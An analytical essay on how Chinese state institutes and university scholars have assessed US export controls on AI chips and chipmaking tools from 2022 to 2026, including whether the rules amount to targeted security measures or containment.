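# Chinese think-tank and academic assessments of US semiconductor controls

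## The US chip rules and the Chinese institutions that assessed them

In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), along with the machines and software needed to make them. It has revised the rules repeatedly since then. American officials presented the rules as a targeted security measure, aimed at military uses and designed to spare civilian industry as far as possible. The Chinese government called them containment, an attempt to hold back China's overall technological and economic rise. Researchers at Chinese state institutes and universities have written extensively about which description is accurate and how China should respond. Some have also asked whether the two governments can usefully discuss the dangers of advanced AI while one withholds chips from the other.

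An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. The largest models need thousands of these chips working together, so a regulator can limit a chip's speed, its memory or its links to other chips.

A lithography tool uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and finer patterns fit more computing power on a chip. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it.

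An export licence is a government's permission to ship a particular product to a particular buyer. Under a "presumption of denial", US officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them to approve it, while under "case-by-case review" they judge each application on its merits.

### The rules from 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first package on 7 October 2022 and brought it into force in stages over two weeks. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists nine changes. The central ones required licences for high-performance computing chips, goods for Chinese supercomputers, and supplies to any factory in China that makes chips past a certain level of sophistication. For logic chips, which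 do the computing, the threshold was 16 or 14 nanometres. (The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller one means a newer generation.) Memory chips had separate thresholds. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories past these thresholds faced a presumption of denial, while BIS reviewed applications for multinational-owned factories in China case by case. Mature chips, usually those of 28 nanometres and above, remained mostly unrestricted.

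The package applied well beyond the United States. US citizens and residents now needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, regardless of who had supplied the equipment. BIS also claimed authority over some chips that foreign companies make abroad, because American technology goes into them. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the Biden-era rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes layered controls that cover chips, then the software and machines used to make them, then the components of those machines. If China lost access to one layer, the next would be closed to it as well.

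Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market for AI chips, adapted quickly by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its best products with slower links between chips to stay just within the limits. In October 2023 BIS changed its thresholds to catch them and extended the controls to 43 more countries so that Chinese buyers could not order through them. The Netherlands had meanwhile agreed to restrict some of ASML's better deep-ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than its extreme-ultraviolet ones. In 2023 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, well beyond the US limit. SMIC had made the processor with the older deep-ultraviolet machines by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser ones and exposing them one after another.

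The third package, in December 2024, targeted high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips with many very short connections to the processor. It delivers data quickly enough to keep a fast processor from sitting idle. BIS banned sales to China of HBM2E and higher grades, which Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered. It also added 140 companies to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence, and claimed jurisdiction over more chipmaking equipment made outside the United States. Restricting advanced chip production without affecting ordinary production is hard. According to CSIS, SMIC carried wafers between an advanced plant and an older one on an overhead track, so a supplier to the older plant was in effect supplying both. BIS told exporters to treat such physical links as a warning sign.

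The core of all three packages remains in force in December 2026. Since they were issued, BIS has mostly changed how it treats particular chips, owners and routes around the rules, and the record of those changes is much less tidy.

### Reversals since 2025

The Biden administration's last big step, in January 2025, was the AI diffusion rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips and controlled the export of certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. In May 2025 BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another. Many accounts date the repeal to that month, but the rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, analyses the rule that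 made this change.

In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of electronic design automation (the software engineers use to lay out chips), that they needed licences to sell to China. The department withdrew the requirement in early July, after a round of trade talks, but older limits on software for the most advanced designs stayed in place.

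Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay within American limits, and it went through much the same cycle. Becher's guide for the technology site Built In, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, dates the halt in sales to April 2025 and the reversal to three months later. The H20 has since lost most of its importance because the United States now permits some sales of a far stronger chip.

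BIS published the 50 percent rule on 30 September 2025. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed organisations hold at least half the shares, closing a loophole that had let them buy through unlisted subsidiaries. A month later President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. As that year ran out, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule remains suspended, with about five weeks left.

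BIS gave no reason for the extra two months. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), tied them to the wider trade truce, and China's actions support that. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce extended a suspension of its own, also by two months from 10 November, to carry out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. The matching dates are evidence that the chip rules are not purely a matter of security and that at least one of them has become negotiable in trade talks.

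The largest loosening concerns the H200, an Nvidia chip for training and running advanced models. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow its sale to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January by moving the H200 and comparable chips, such as AMD's MI325X, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country, and the buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale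 in the United States, which on a plain reading excludes the H20, which Nvidia made for China.

It is hard to say how many chips this has put into Chinese data centres. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing figures, which AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported from Reuters. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips.

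Approval has not guaranteed delivery, though. In July a Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that there had been "very few" shipments, and Reuters later found that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She did not say why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report, adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Either most of the sales fell outside that quarter or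 one of the figures is wrong. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips there have already cleared US controls and are being held up by Chinese restrictions.

While H200 sales were stalling, Washington tightened other rules. The rule of 19 November 2026 covers remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power in a data centre abroad instead of importing chips. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, a small number for a modern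 data centre. Operators who already serve Chinese customers on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also imposed licence requirements on AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American-owned buyers, because it suspected that chips were being diverted to China through those countries.

### The purpose Washington gave

In its October 2022 announcement, BIS justified the controls by saying that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, described the aim as keeping "sensitive technologies with military applications" from China's military, intelligence and security services. A year later, the heading of BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*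 (2023) again gave Chinese military modernisation as the reason.

From the start, the controls were also meant to preserve a US technological lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had argued in a September 2022 speech that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain key technologies. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that BIS officials cited this goal at their public briefing on 13 October, six days after the announcement. Sullivan's better-known phrase for the policy was "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a short list of technologies. The phrase reassures foreign readers that the list is short, but it leaves the purpose of the controls unclear. Who uses the chips matters for keeping them away from an army, but not for keeping a lead over a country.

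Under the Trump administration the official wording changed again. The H200 rule of January 2026 refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and BIS quoted Kessler as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is a commercial argument as much as a security one. For the remote-access rule of November 2026, BIS (2026) gave the narrower purpose of stopping Chinese users from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It now calls the products in question "super intelligence" chips. Chinese analysts therefore had several publicly stated official purposes to choose from.

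### The institutions

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) in Beijing has the closest ties to the security services of any institution whose analysts took up these questions. Foreign scholars have long identified it as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Its researchers write for the leadership and also for the public, mainly in the journal *Contemporary International Relations*. Looking for threats is a large part of their job at the ministry, which is a reason for caution when they report one.

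The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is a state academy that answers directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. It has dozens of institutes, so it is rarely safe to attribute a view to CASS as a whole. For example, its Institute of American Studies employs specialists in US politics, while its Institute of World Economics and Politics employs mostly economists, and the two can assess the same export rule differently.

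The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) answer to the Shanghai municipal government. They do much of the same work as the Beijing institutes, but at some distance from the ministries. Shanghai's economy depends heavily on foreign trade, and the city is home to a good part of China's chip industry.

The university centers form a looser group. Tsinghua University in Beijing set up its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in 2018 under Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the center specializes in unofficial dialogue with Americans, including on AI. Fudan University in Shanghai has had a Center for American Studies since 1985. Peking University's relevant work comes from its School of International Studies and its Institute of International and Strategic Studies. Renmin University, also in Beijing, has international relations scholars and the Chongyang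 Institute for Financial Studies, a think tank founded with a private investor's donation, whose staff frequently appear in the media. All four universities answer to the Ministry of Education, and each has a Communist Party committee that ranks above its president.

None of these institutions is independent in the sense that an American or European reader would understand. The chain of command shows who could stop an author from publishing and who might see that author's private memos, but it is a poor guide to what the author thinks. Scholars in the same department disagree in print about American intentions. Professors can usually write in a more personal tone than CICIR staff can. Retired officials such as Fu Ying can sometimes be more personal than either, because everyone assumes that these officials know the limits.

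### What published work can show

Chinese analysts write about the chip rules in journal papers, newspaper columns and internal reports, and the choice affects what they say. Journal papers are for other scholars and the officials who read journals. They appear months after the event, cite sources, and have room for distinctions, such as between what the Pentagon wants and what the Commerce Department wants. Newspaper columns are for the public. Those in English are for foreigners, and their writers are often trying to influence Washington as well as describe it. Institutes and universities also send short internal reports to Party and government offices. Analysts may well be blunter about Chinese weaknesses in these reports than anywhere else, but this is a guess, because outsiders almost never see them.

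*Elite China Reacts to Export Controls* (2023), a batch of Chinese commentary translated by Irene Zhang and Nicholas Welch for the newsletter ChinaTalk, includes an item from the "Zhongsheng" column of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Zhang and Welch explain that the pen name marks the column as a statement of the central leadership's position on world affairs. The item took American "containment and suppression" for granted and argued that cutting economic ties could not stop China's progress. It is strong evidence of what the leadership wanted people to hear in February 2023, but almost none of what Chinese specialists had concluded on their own.

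The same collection contains an opposite case. In early 2023, Wu Zihao published an essay against overconfidence in the Chinese chip industry. Wu was a self-described twenty-year veteran of semiconductors and a former employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in advanced chipmaking. Wu expected that a production line using only Chinese equipment would still be generations behind in 2030, and blamed "wolf-warrior" thinking, slang for aggressive nationalism, for hiding how bad things were. Within a day, the essay disappeared from WeChat, China's dominant messaging and publishing app, and from other platforms.

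Wu was hardly a dissident. The essay saw nothing wrong with wanting to upset the existing order, and it advised China to lie low until it could strike effectively. It did not defend the American rules either. The deleted text gave a gloomy estimate of Chinese capability and was somewhat rude about patriots. Zhang and Welch do not say who took it down or why, and one deletion cannot show how common deletions are. They also translated a column from the business magazine *Caixin* in which Gu Wenjun, a chip industry analyst, warned against cutting ties with foreign suppliers "in a fit of rage". They do not mention that column being deleted, so some criticism gets through, at least when it is polite and appears in a business magazine.

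Academic standing does not always keep a report from being taken down. At the end of January 2022, months before the chip rules, the Institute of International and Strategic Studies at Peking University published a report on technological competition with the United States. The report concluded that decoupling, the cutting of trade, investment and technology ties, would hurt both countries, but China more. It disappeared from the institute's website within about a week.

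These removals affect how much weight different kinds of statement deserve. If most analysts would call the rules containment in public whatever they believed in private, one more paper that does so is weak evidence of what its author believes, though its arguments may still be good and deserve an answer. A published paper that finds limited American aims, or admits that the rules hurt, is stronger evidence because its author took some risk to write it. Pessimistic analysts may also be more common than the small number of pessimistic papers suggests. But the removals don't show that Chinese analysts secretly agree with Washington, since many people with no censor to fear, including some Americans, also think the rules go well beyond military use.

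Most foreign readers depend on translators, who choose which pieces to translate. The ChinaTalk collection, titled "Elite China", includes the *People's Daily* column, pieces by Wu, an industry insider, and Gu, a market analyst, and an investigation by the business magazine *Caijing* into how much Huawei would suffer. It has no CICIR or CASS paper. A cautious forty-page article in a CASS journal has little chance of being translated when it competes with an essay that the authorities have just removed. Translation can also work against censorship, and foreigners can still read Wu's argument because Zhang and Welch translated it. A reader who knows only the translated material will probably overestimate how often Chinese writers are furious or in despair.

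Claims that this writing influences Chinese government policy need more support than they usually get. Commentators most often argue from timing, crediting an analyst who recommended a measure some months before the government adopted it. But officials also ask scholars to explain and defend decisions they have already made in private, so a paper may appear before a policy is announced but after it was decided. An institute's closeness to power does not prove influence either, because a CICIR analyst may have readers in an intelligence ministry and still fail to persuade them.

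Better evidence would be a recommendation with an unusual feature, such as a particular threshold, target or phrase, that turns up in the later policy and had no other obvious source. A call for "more self-reliance" would not qualify, because the government has wanted for decades to replace foreign technology with Chinese technology. A paper trail would be better still. Chinese leaders write comments, known as *pishi*, on internal reports that they like, and universities count these towards promotion, so authors sometimes disclose that they have received one. A *pishi* proves that a leader read the report, or at least its summary, and wanted someone to act on it or think about it. Official accounts also occasionally name advisers. When the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI in April 2025, the public summary identified the lecturer as Zheng Nanning,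 an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University. This shows that Zheng had access to the leaders, but judging whether he influenced them would also require knowing what they had intended to do before the lecture, which the Politburo does not publish.

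## What separates a targeted security measure from containment

A targeted security measure is defined mainly by what it covers, which should depend on military relevance, while containment is defined by its makers' aim of holding China back whatever the technology is for. The two can therefore overlap, although most of the public argument treats them as opposites. A government could write a short list of controlled products precisely because it wanted to hold a whole country back.

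*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with the West's Cold War export controls, describes the yard in Sullivan's "small yard, high fence" as holding only advanced technology with military relevance. On that reading, at least, the approach is a targeted security measure.

Four questions help to distinguish a targeted security measure from containment. Does the rule apply to certain uses or to a country? Are its technical limits based on a military task or on how far China has advanced? Do the policymakers behind it want to deny something to China's army or to keep a lead? Would they drop the rule if Chinese civilian buyers could prove that nothing they bought would ever reach the army? Most of the answers about scope and limits can be found in the regulations themselves. Motives are harder to establish, and the best evidence for them is what officials said.

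### What the regulations cover

The October 2022 rule plainly targets China as a whole. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an exporter needs a licence to send a listed chip to anyone in China, so a hospital and a missile laboratory both face a presumption of denial. The rule also contains what BIS calls end-use controls, but these cover building supercomputers and making advanced chips. BIS defines a supercomputer by its computing power and physical volume, so a weather service's machine would count.

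The main exception, case-by-case review for foreign-owned factories, is consistent with both a targeted security measure and containment. A factory owned by a South Korean company is less likely to supply the Chinese army, and it also does less for China's own chip industry.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a lower tier with a real end-use test. Exporters could send some less powerful data-centre chips to China after notifying the government and waiting up to 25 days for objections, but not to military users or for military purposes. The control did not cover many chips for consumer devices. The rules therefore restricted the most powerful chips by country and weaker ones by use, and the lower tier best fits the official description.

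Technical limits are harder to judge because a fixed limit can restrict China more than one that rises as chips improve. Suppose the best American chips are generation ten and the United States lets China buy generation eight. Under a sliding scale, the limit rises to ten when the best chips reach twelve, and China stays two generations behind. If the limit stays at eight, the gap doubles to four. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* attributes the fixed approach to the Biden administration. Earlier controls had let China advance as long as it stayed behind, whereas Biden officials meant to hold the 2022 thresholds constant while chips elsewhere improved.

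Knowing whether the thresholds move is not much use without knowing what they depend on. One commenter told BIS that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips, which the rules don't restrict. If that is right, it would be rather odd for the thresholds to depend on the weapons China has now. BIS partly conceded the point in its published replies. It said that some Chinese weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but that hypersonic missiles do, as do the supercomputers that help to design weapons.

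In another reply, BIS described its targets as "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations needed and that China did not make. That ties the controls to Chinese weakness, but it is also ordinary export-control practice, since withholding something a country already makes achieves little.

### Sullivan's speech

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), delivered on 16 September, three weeks before the first chip rules, Sullivan gave his reasons for seeking "as large of a lead as possible". He said the United States had previously used a sliding scale, trying to stay only "a couple of generations ahead". He considered this out of date for "foundational" technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

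A lead over a whole country is hard to describe as a purely military aim, and one that is "as large as possible" has no natural stopping point. Sullivan also praised US and allied controls on Russia, saying they had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. In his view, they had shown that export controls could be a "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries as well as a preventive tool.

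Sullivan promised controls "tailored to our national security concerns" and did not call for holding back China's economy. He wanted to do more than deny chips to China's military, but less than stop the country's rise. How much less depends on how much of a modern economy relies on the technologies he chose. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy, and suggested that about a fifth of technologies would determine eighty percent of America's overall success. A reader in Beijing who believed him could reasonably conclude that falling far behind in those few fields would mean falling behind in general.

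BIS linked its rules to Sullivan's speech. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, the text of the bureau's October briefing, Kendler (2022) cited Sullivan's goal and told exporters that it was what the measures "seek to accomplish". Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, also said BIS had kept the rules narrow to spare ordinary commerce, and called them "both comprehensive and targeted". When a commenter later cited Sullivan's speech as evidence of a major change in policy, BIS replied that he had been previewing the policy and that the rules were consistent with it.

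American law helps to explain why officials saw no contradiction. According to BIS's 2023 rule, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 treats American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as a requirement of national security. If so, keeping that lead is a security aim. Whether a control is meant to preserve the lead seems decisive in Beijing, but in Washington it hardly distinguishes a targeted security measure from containment. However, in the 2026 essay *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, the American technology consultant Triolo cites former BIS official Kevin Wolf for the view that export controls were not designed to preserve technological dominance.

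If China's companies had no connection to its army, some version of the rules would probably remain, though perhaps a milder one. Nobody can test this, but Sullivan's reason for the rules would still apply. So would BIS's concern about surveillance and human rights abuses, which has more to do with the police than the army and is not about holding back an economy either. The 2022 rule even mentions China's intention to lead the world in AI by 2030 in the passage explaining the military danger.

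### The A800, with numbers

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800, on the same scale BIS now uses in its remote-access rule. BIS gave the example of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which scores 4,800 (300 times 16).

Nvidia's published speed for the A100 is 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). The chip met both conditions, though its link speed of 600 gigabytes per second was exactly at the threshold.

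Nvidia cut the A800's link speed to 400 GB/s. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the other main specifications stayed the same or nearly so. Nvidia said in a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune that the chip met the government's "clear test" and could not be reprogrammed to exceed the limit.

An A100 can send 600 gigabytes in one second, while an A800 takes a second and a half. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results, but they can do some of their calculations while the data is moving, so training slows down by less than the data transfer does. BIS later concluded that some chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable" training ability. Allen (2025) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on H800s, the other chip that Nvidia had slowed for China.

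The 2023 rule dropped link speed as a condition. A chip fell into the strictest tier if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (its score divided by its area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.04. The A800 has essentially the same silicon, so its density is about the same.

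| | A100 | A800 | 2022 limit | 2023 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing score | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Link speed (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 600 | none |
| Performance density | about 6.04 | about 6.04 | none | 5.92, if the score is at least 1,600 |
| How the limits combine | | | both needed | either is enough |

The A800 exceeded both of the 2023 limits, though its processing score alone would have been enough to restrict it. BIS added the density limit to stop buyers from getting around the processing limit by ordering more of the smaller chips. Three chips that score 1,600 have the same combined score as one that scores 4,800.

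The revised regulation keeps the processing limit of 4,800 and applies a lower figure of 1,600 only to dense chips. The CSIS guide to the Biden-era rules describes the revision as a reduction from 4,800 to 1,600, and a Chinese abridgement from Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies repeats this. A reader of either summary could easily think that Washington had cut the permitted computing power by two-thirds across the board, which would support the containment argument much better than the actual change does. However, BIS did expand the controls and said that it was doing so.

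American officials saw this as closing a gap that Nvidia had found in rules meant to restrict chips for training advanced AI. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

From the Chinese side, Nvidia had obeyed a published limit and its customers had bought the chips legally. Washington then decided the chips were too good and changed the limit. Raimondo's wording somewhat supports this reading, because she objected to China's AI work in general, not only its military's. Triolo adds that Washington also restricted Nvidia's next redesign, the H20, in 2025, when officials realised how well it ran trained AI models.

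The restriction of the A800 does not show whether the controls are a targeted security measure or containment, because BIS had a reason to restrict the chip in either case. A better test would be how BIS treated a chip that was valuable to Chinese companies and useless to the Chinese military, but no general-purpose AI chip fits that description.

### From the rules to a purpose

The argument for containment usually starts from the scope of the rules, which apply to all of China and therefore hurt civilian AI developers who have nothing to do with the army. The United States also changes its limits when Chinese buyers find something good enough below them, so, the argument goes, the purpose must be to hold China back.

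The conclusion also depends on the premise, which people seldom state, that a government with only military aims would not have written such rules. In their replies, Americans mostly dispute that premise.

The observations are largely sound. On the harm, CSIS's study of China's chip strategy found that the 2022 policy "actively degrades" the best that China's chip industry can do, and that it set leading companies, including SMIC, back by years. *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), a client note from the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, predicted damage to China's chip and supercomputer industries and said this "was clearly the point". The firm had no inside knowledge of the government's motives, but its note shows that the suspicion is not confined to Chinese analysts.

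The main American reply concerns military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and business and the defence sector. Many older controls applied only if an exporter knew that a sale would help a prohibited military use. BIS argued in 2022 that fusion makes this hard to know. An exporter might sell chips to a university with no way to find out that another department would use them to design missiles. If officials cannot tell military buyers from civilian ones, they can end up restricting sales to the whole country even when their aim is purely military.

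Triolo doubts this. He calls military-civil fusion a vague policy that resembles what every country's armed forces do, and observes that most AI in China has civilian uses, while leading American AI companies work openly with the US military. These are fair points about double standards, but they don't really address BIS's concern about the minority of buyers it cannot identify.

Some Americans make a much stronger claim. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, argues that AI's dual use makes the civilian-military distinction "meaningless". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington institute, wrote in a 2025 public comment that military-civil fusion would rapidly turn any private-sector innovation into a weapon. Sullivan himself later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China has "no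 meaningful separation" between the civilian and military realms.

This version justifies country-wide controls, but anyone who uses it to persuade Chinese readers that the rules are limited comes close to conceding that they are not. If every civilian advance in AI is also a military one, then keeping AI from China's army means keeping it from China as a whole, and there is no civilian development left for a targeted measure to spare. BIS's more modest claim, that officials often cannot tell which buyers are military, at least implies that better checks would allow more trade.

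The other reply is that an effect does not prove intent. A city that closes a bridge for repairs knows it will delay commuters but doesn't intend to. BIS told commenters in 2023 that it had not imposed the controls as "protective trade measures" or meant to affect older kinds of chips, though there might be spillovers.

Asking what would count as failure is one way to separate a side effect from a goal. If Chinese companies built excellent civilian AI and the army gained nothing from it, a government with purely military aims should be content, but one that wanted the largest possible lead would not be. In her October 2022 briefing, Kendler put BIS closer to the second position. Calling the damage to Chinese companies a side effect is therefore a good answer to anyone who infers containment from that damage, but a much weaker one to someone who quotes American officials.

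### Narrow rules with a containing purpose

Alternatively, Washington may have restricted a few products because so much else depends on them. The CSIS guide takes roughly this view, describing the layered controls as "engineered to degrade" China's AI capabilities over time. Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, agreed in an interview with The Wire China that the 2022 controls were meant to limit China's future capacity rather than cripple it at once. He had called his original analysis "Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI".

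This reading explains facts that the other two struggle to explain. All-out containment doesn't explain why the United States left mature chips and most consumer devices alone, and a purely military aim doesn't explain the talk of keeping the largest possible lead. But this reading fits almost any evidence, since both narrow and broad rules seem to confirm it. Its supporters should say what would count against it. A return to the sliding scale would, and the H200 decision of January 2026 was at least a step in that direction.

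Chinese writers have words for all of these readings, but English translations tend to blur the distinctions. The usual word for containment is 遏制 (*èzhì*), also used for America's Cold War policy towards the Soviet Union. The related 遏压 (*èyā*) adds the idea of pressing down. An author who uses either word is normally accusing the United States of trying to hold back China as a whole.

Another word, 扼制, is pronounced the same as 遏制, but its first character means to grip or throttle. *美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制*, the Peking University abridgement (Harithas and Schumacher, 2025), opens with an editor's note that uses 扼制 for what the United States is trying to do to China's momentum in AI. The charge is serious, but it concerns one field, and translating the word as "containment" makes it sound broader. The abridgement also uses 扼杀 (*èshā*), "to strangle", following the CSIS original, which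 heads its account of the 2022 rules "Strangling with Intent".

The most common phrase may be 卡脖子 (*qiǎ bózi*), "to seize by the neck", which translators usually render as "chokepoint" or "stranglehold". It describes a dependence on foreign suppliers, so an author can use it without taking a view of American motives. In 2018, four years before the chip rules, the newspaper of China's science ministry ran a series on 35 chokepoint technologies. Seven of them relate directly to semiconductors, according to CSIS's study of China's chip strategy.

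The Chinese version of "small yard, high fence" is 小院高墙 (*xiǎoyuàn gāoqiáng*), literally "small yard, high wall". The word for the narrowness of the controls is 精准 (*jīngzhǔn*), "precise", which does not necessarily imply approval. Combined with the ordinary word for containment, it forms 精准遏制, "precision containment", which describes narrow rules that serve a broad purpose.

Chinese officials also complain of 泛化国家安全 (*fànhuà guójiā ānquán*), or overstretching national security. Taken literally, this is a milder accusation than containment, because it implies that national security has a proper scope, which Washington has exceeded. Officials often make both accusations in the same statement.

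## The case that the rules are comprehensive containment

Some Chinese analysts already saw US policy as containment before BIS issued its October 2022 rule. In September 2022, Shen Yi, a professor of international politics at Fudan, and Mo Fei, a doctoral student there, finished the report *From "Prevention" to "Containment"*. Thomas des Garets Geddes translated long extracts for ChinaTalk. Shen and Mo argued that Washington wanted to "lock up" China's rise, reduce its international influence and make it more dependent on the United States. They saw the rivalry as a contest over economic development and domestic governance rather than a traditional military struggle.

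If that last claim is right and the rivalry isn't military, restrictions on chips can hardly have a mainly military purpose, whatever the regulations say. Shen and Mo were reacting to the restrictions of 1 September 2022, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, and they knew that stricter controls were on the way. The October rule seemed to confirm the diagnosis they had already made. Shen is not a detached observer. He has written about the FBI questioning him and the United States revoking his visa in 2018, and he has almost two million followers on the social network Weibo.

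On 14 October, a week after the rule, SIIS held a panel of its researchers on the Biden administration's new National Security Strategy. Wang Zhongmei, who directs the institute's work on the international economy, thought American economic policy aimed to curb key Chinese industries, and to limit China's standing in its regional economy while moving supply chains to American allies. Su Liuqiang, a more junior colleague, thought the overall goal was still to preserve US hegemony. Because the panel was discussing a general strategy document, its comments are evidence of how SIIS researchers understood American policy as a whole, but only indirect evidence of how they read the chip rule.

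The Chinese government made a similar accusation, which the academics support with evidence. On 8 October the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to maintain its "technological hegemony". The Tricontinental Institute for Social Research (2023), a left-wing think tank, quotes the statement in *能阅读此文要感谢半导体* ("You can read this thanks to semiconductors").

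### From one company to the whole supply chain

Much of that evidence concerns how far the controls have spread. In *美对华半导体管制的趋势、实施要点与中国因应* ("US semiconductor controls on China: trends, key points and China's response", 2024), Yang Chao of Beijing Forestry University and Li Wei and He Jun of CASS's Institute of Industrial Economics compare controls under the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. They find that the United States moved from limited to full export control, from 5G telecoms to AI, from penalties alone to penalties and incentives, and from acting alone to encircling China with allies.

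Yang and colleagues also argue that the Biden administration put obstacles at every key link of the supply chain by restricting powerful finished chips, the equipment, components and design software needed to make them, and the rental of computing power. The claim about rentals was premature in 2024, but they correctly identified where the controls were heading.

However, a government can restrict every stage in the production of a 7-nanometre processor and leave a 28-nanometre one alone, which is roughly what BIS did. The finding about the supply chain is therefore good evidence that Washington wanted the restrictions on advanced chips to work, but much weaker evidence that it wanted to hold back Chinese industry in general.

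Zhang and Tang (2023) make the same claim about a move from limited to full control, with more support from the regulations. Zhang Xinzhi is a doctoral student at East China Normal University, and Tang Qiaoying is a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Their paper, *拜登政府的芯片产业政策* ("The Biden administration's chip industry policy"), was published in SIIS's journal. They cite the October 2022 rule's new entries on the US control list for high-performance chips (3A090), computers containing them (4A090) and chipmaking equipment (3B090). They also cite section 744.23, which restricts supplies to supercomputers and advanced chip factories even when the goods are not on the list.

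Zhang and Tang's most interesting argument is that the US now controls chip expertise as strictly as expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Section 744.6 of the regulations already restricted what Americans could do to help foreign nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, and BIS put its new limits on work for Chinese chip factories in the same section. They are right that this was a severe step, but it also fits the official purpose, because a government that believed China was designing such weapons on supercomputers might well put the two together.

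Zhang and Tang do not discuss the performance thresholds, which determine how much of the industry the rule does not cover. In their advice to Beijing, they also say that foreign companies could legally adjust their chips to stay within the limits and that Chinese companies could legally rent computing power abroad. Controls with gaps that large were not yet "full". BIS addressed redesigned chips in October 2023 and rented ones in November 2026, so "full" describes the direction of policy better than it describes the rules of early 2023.

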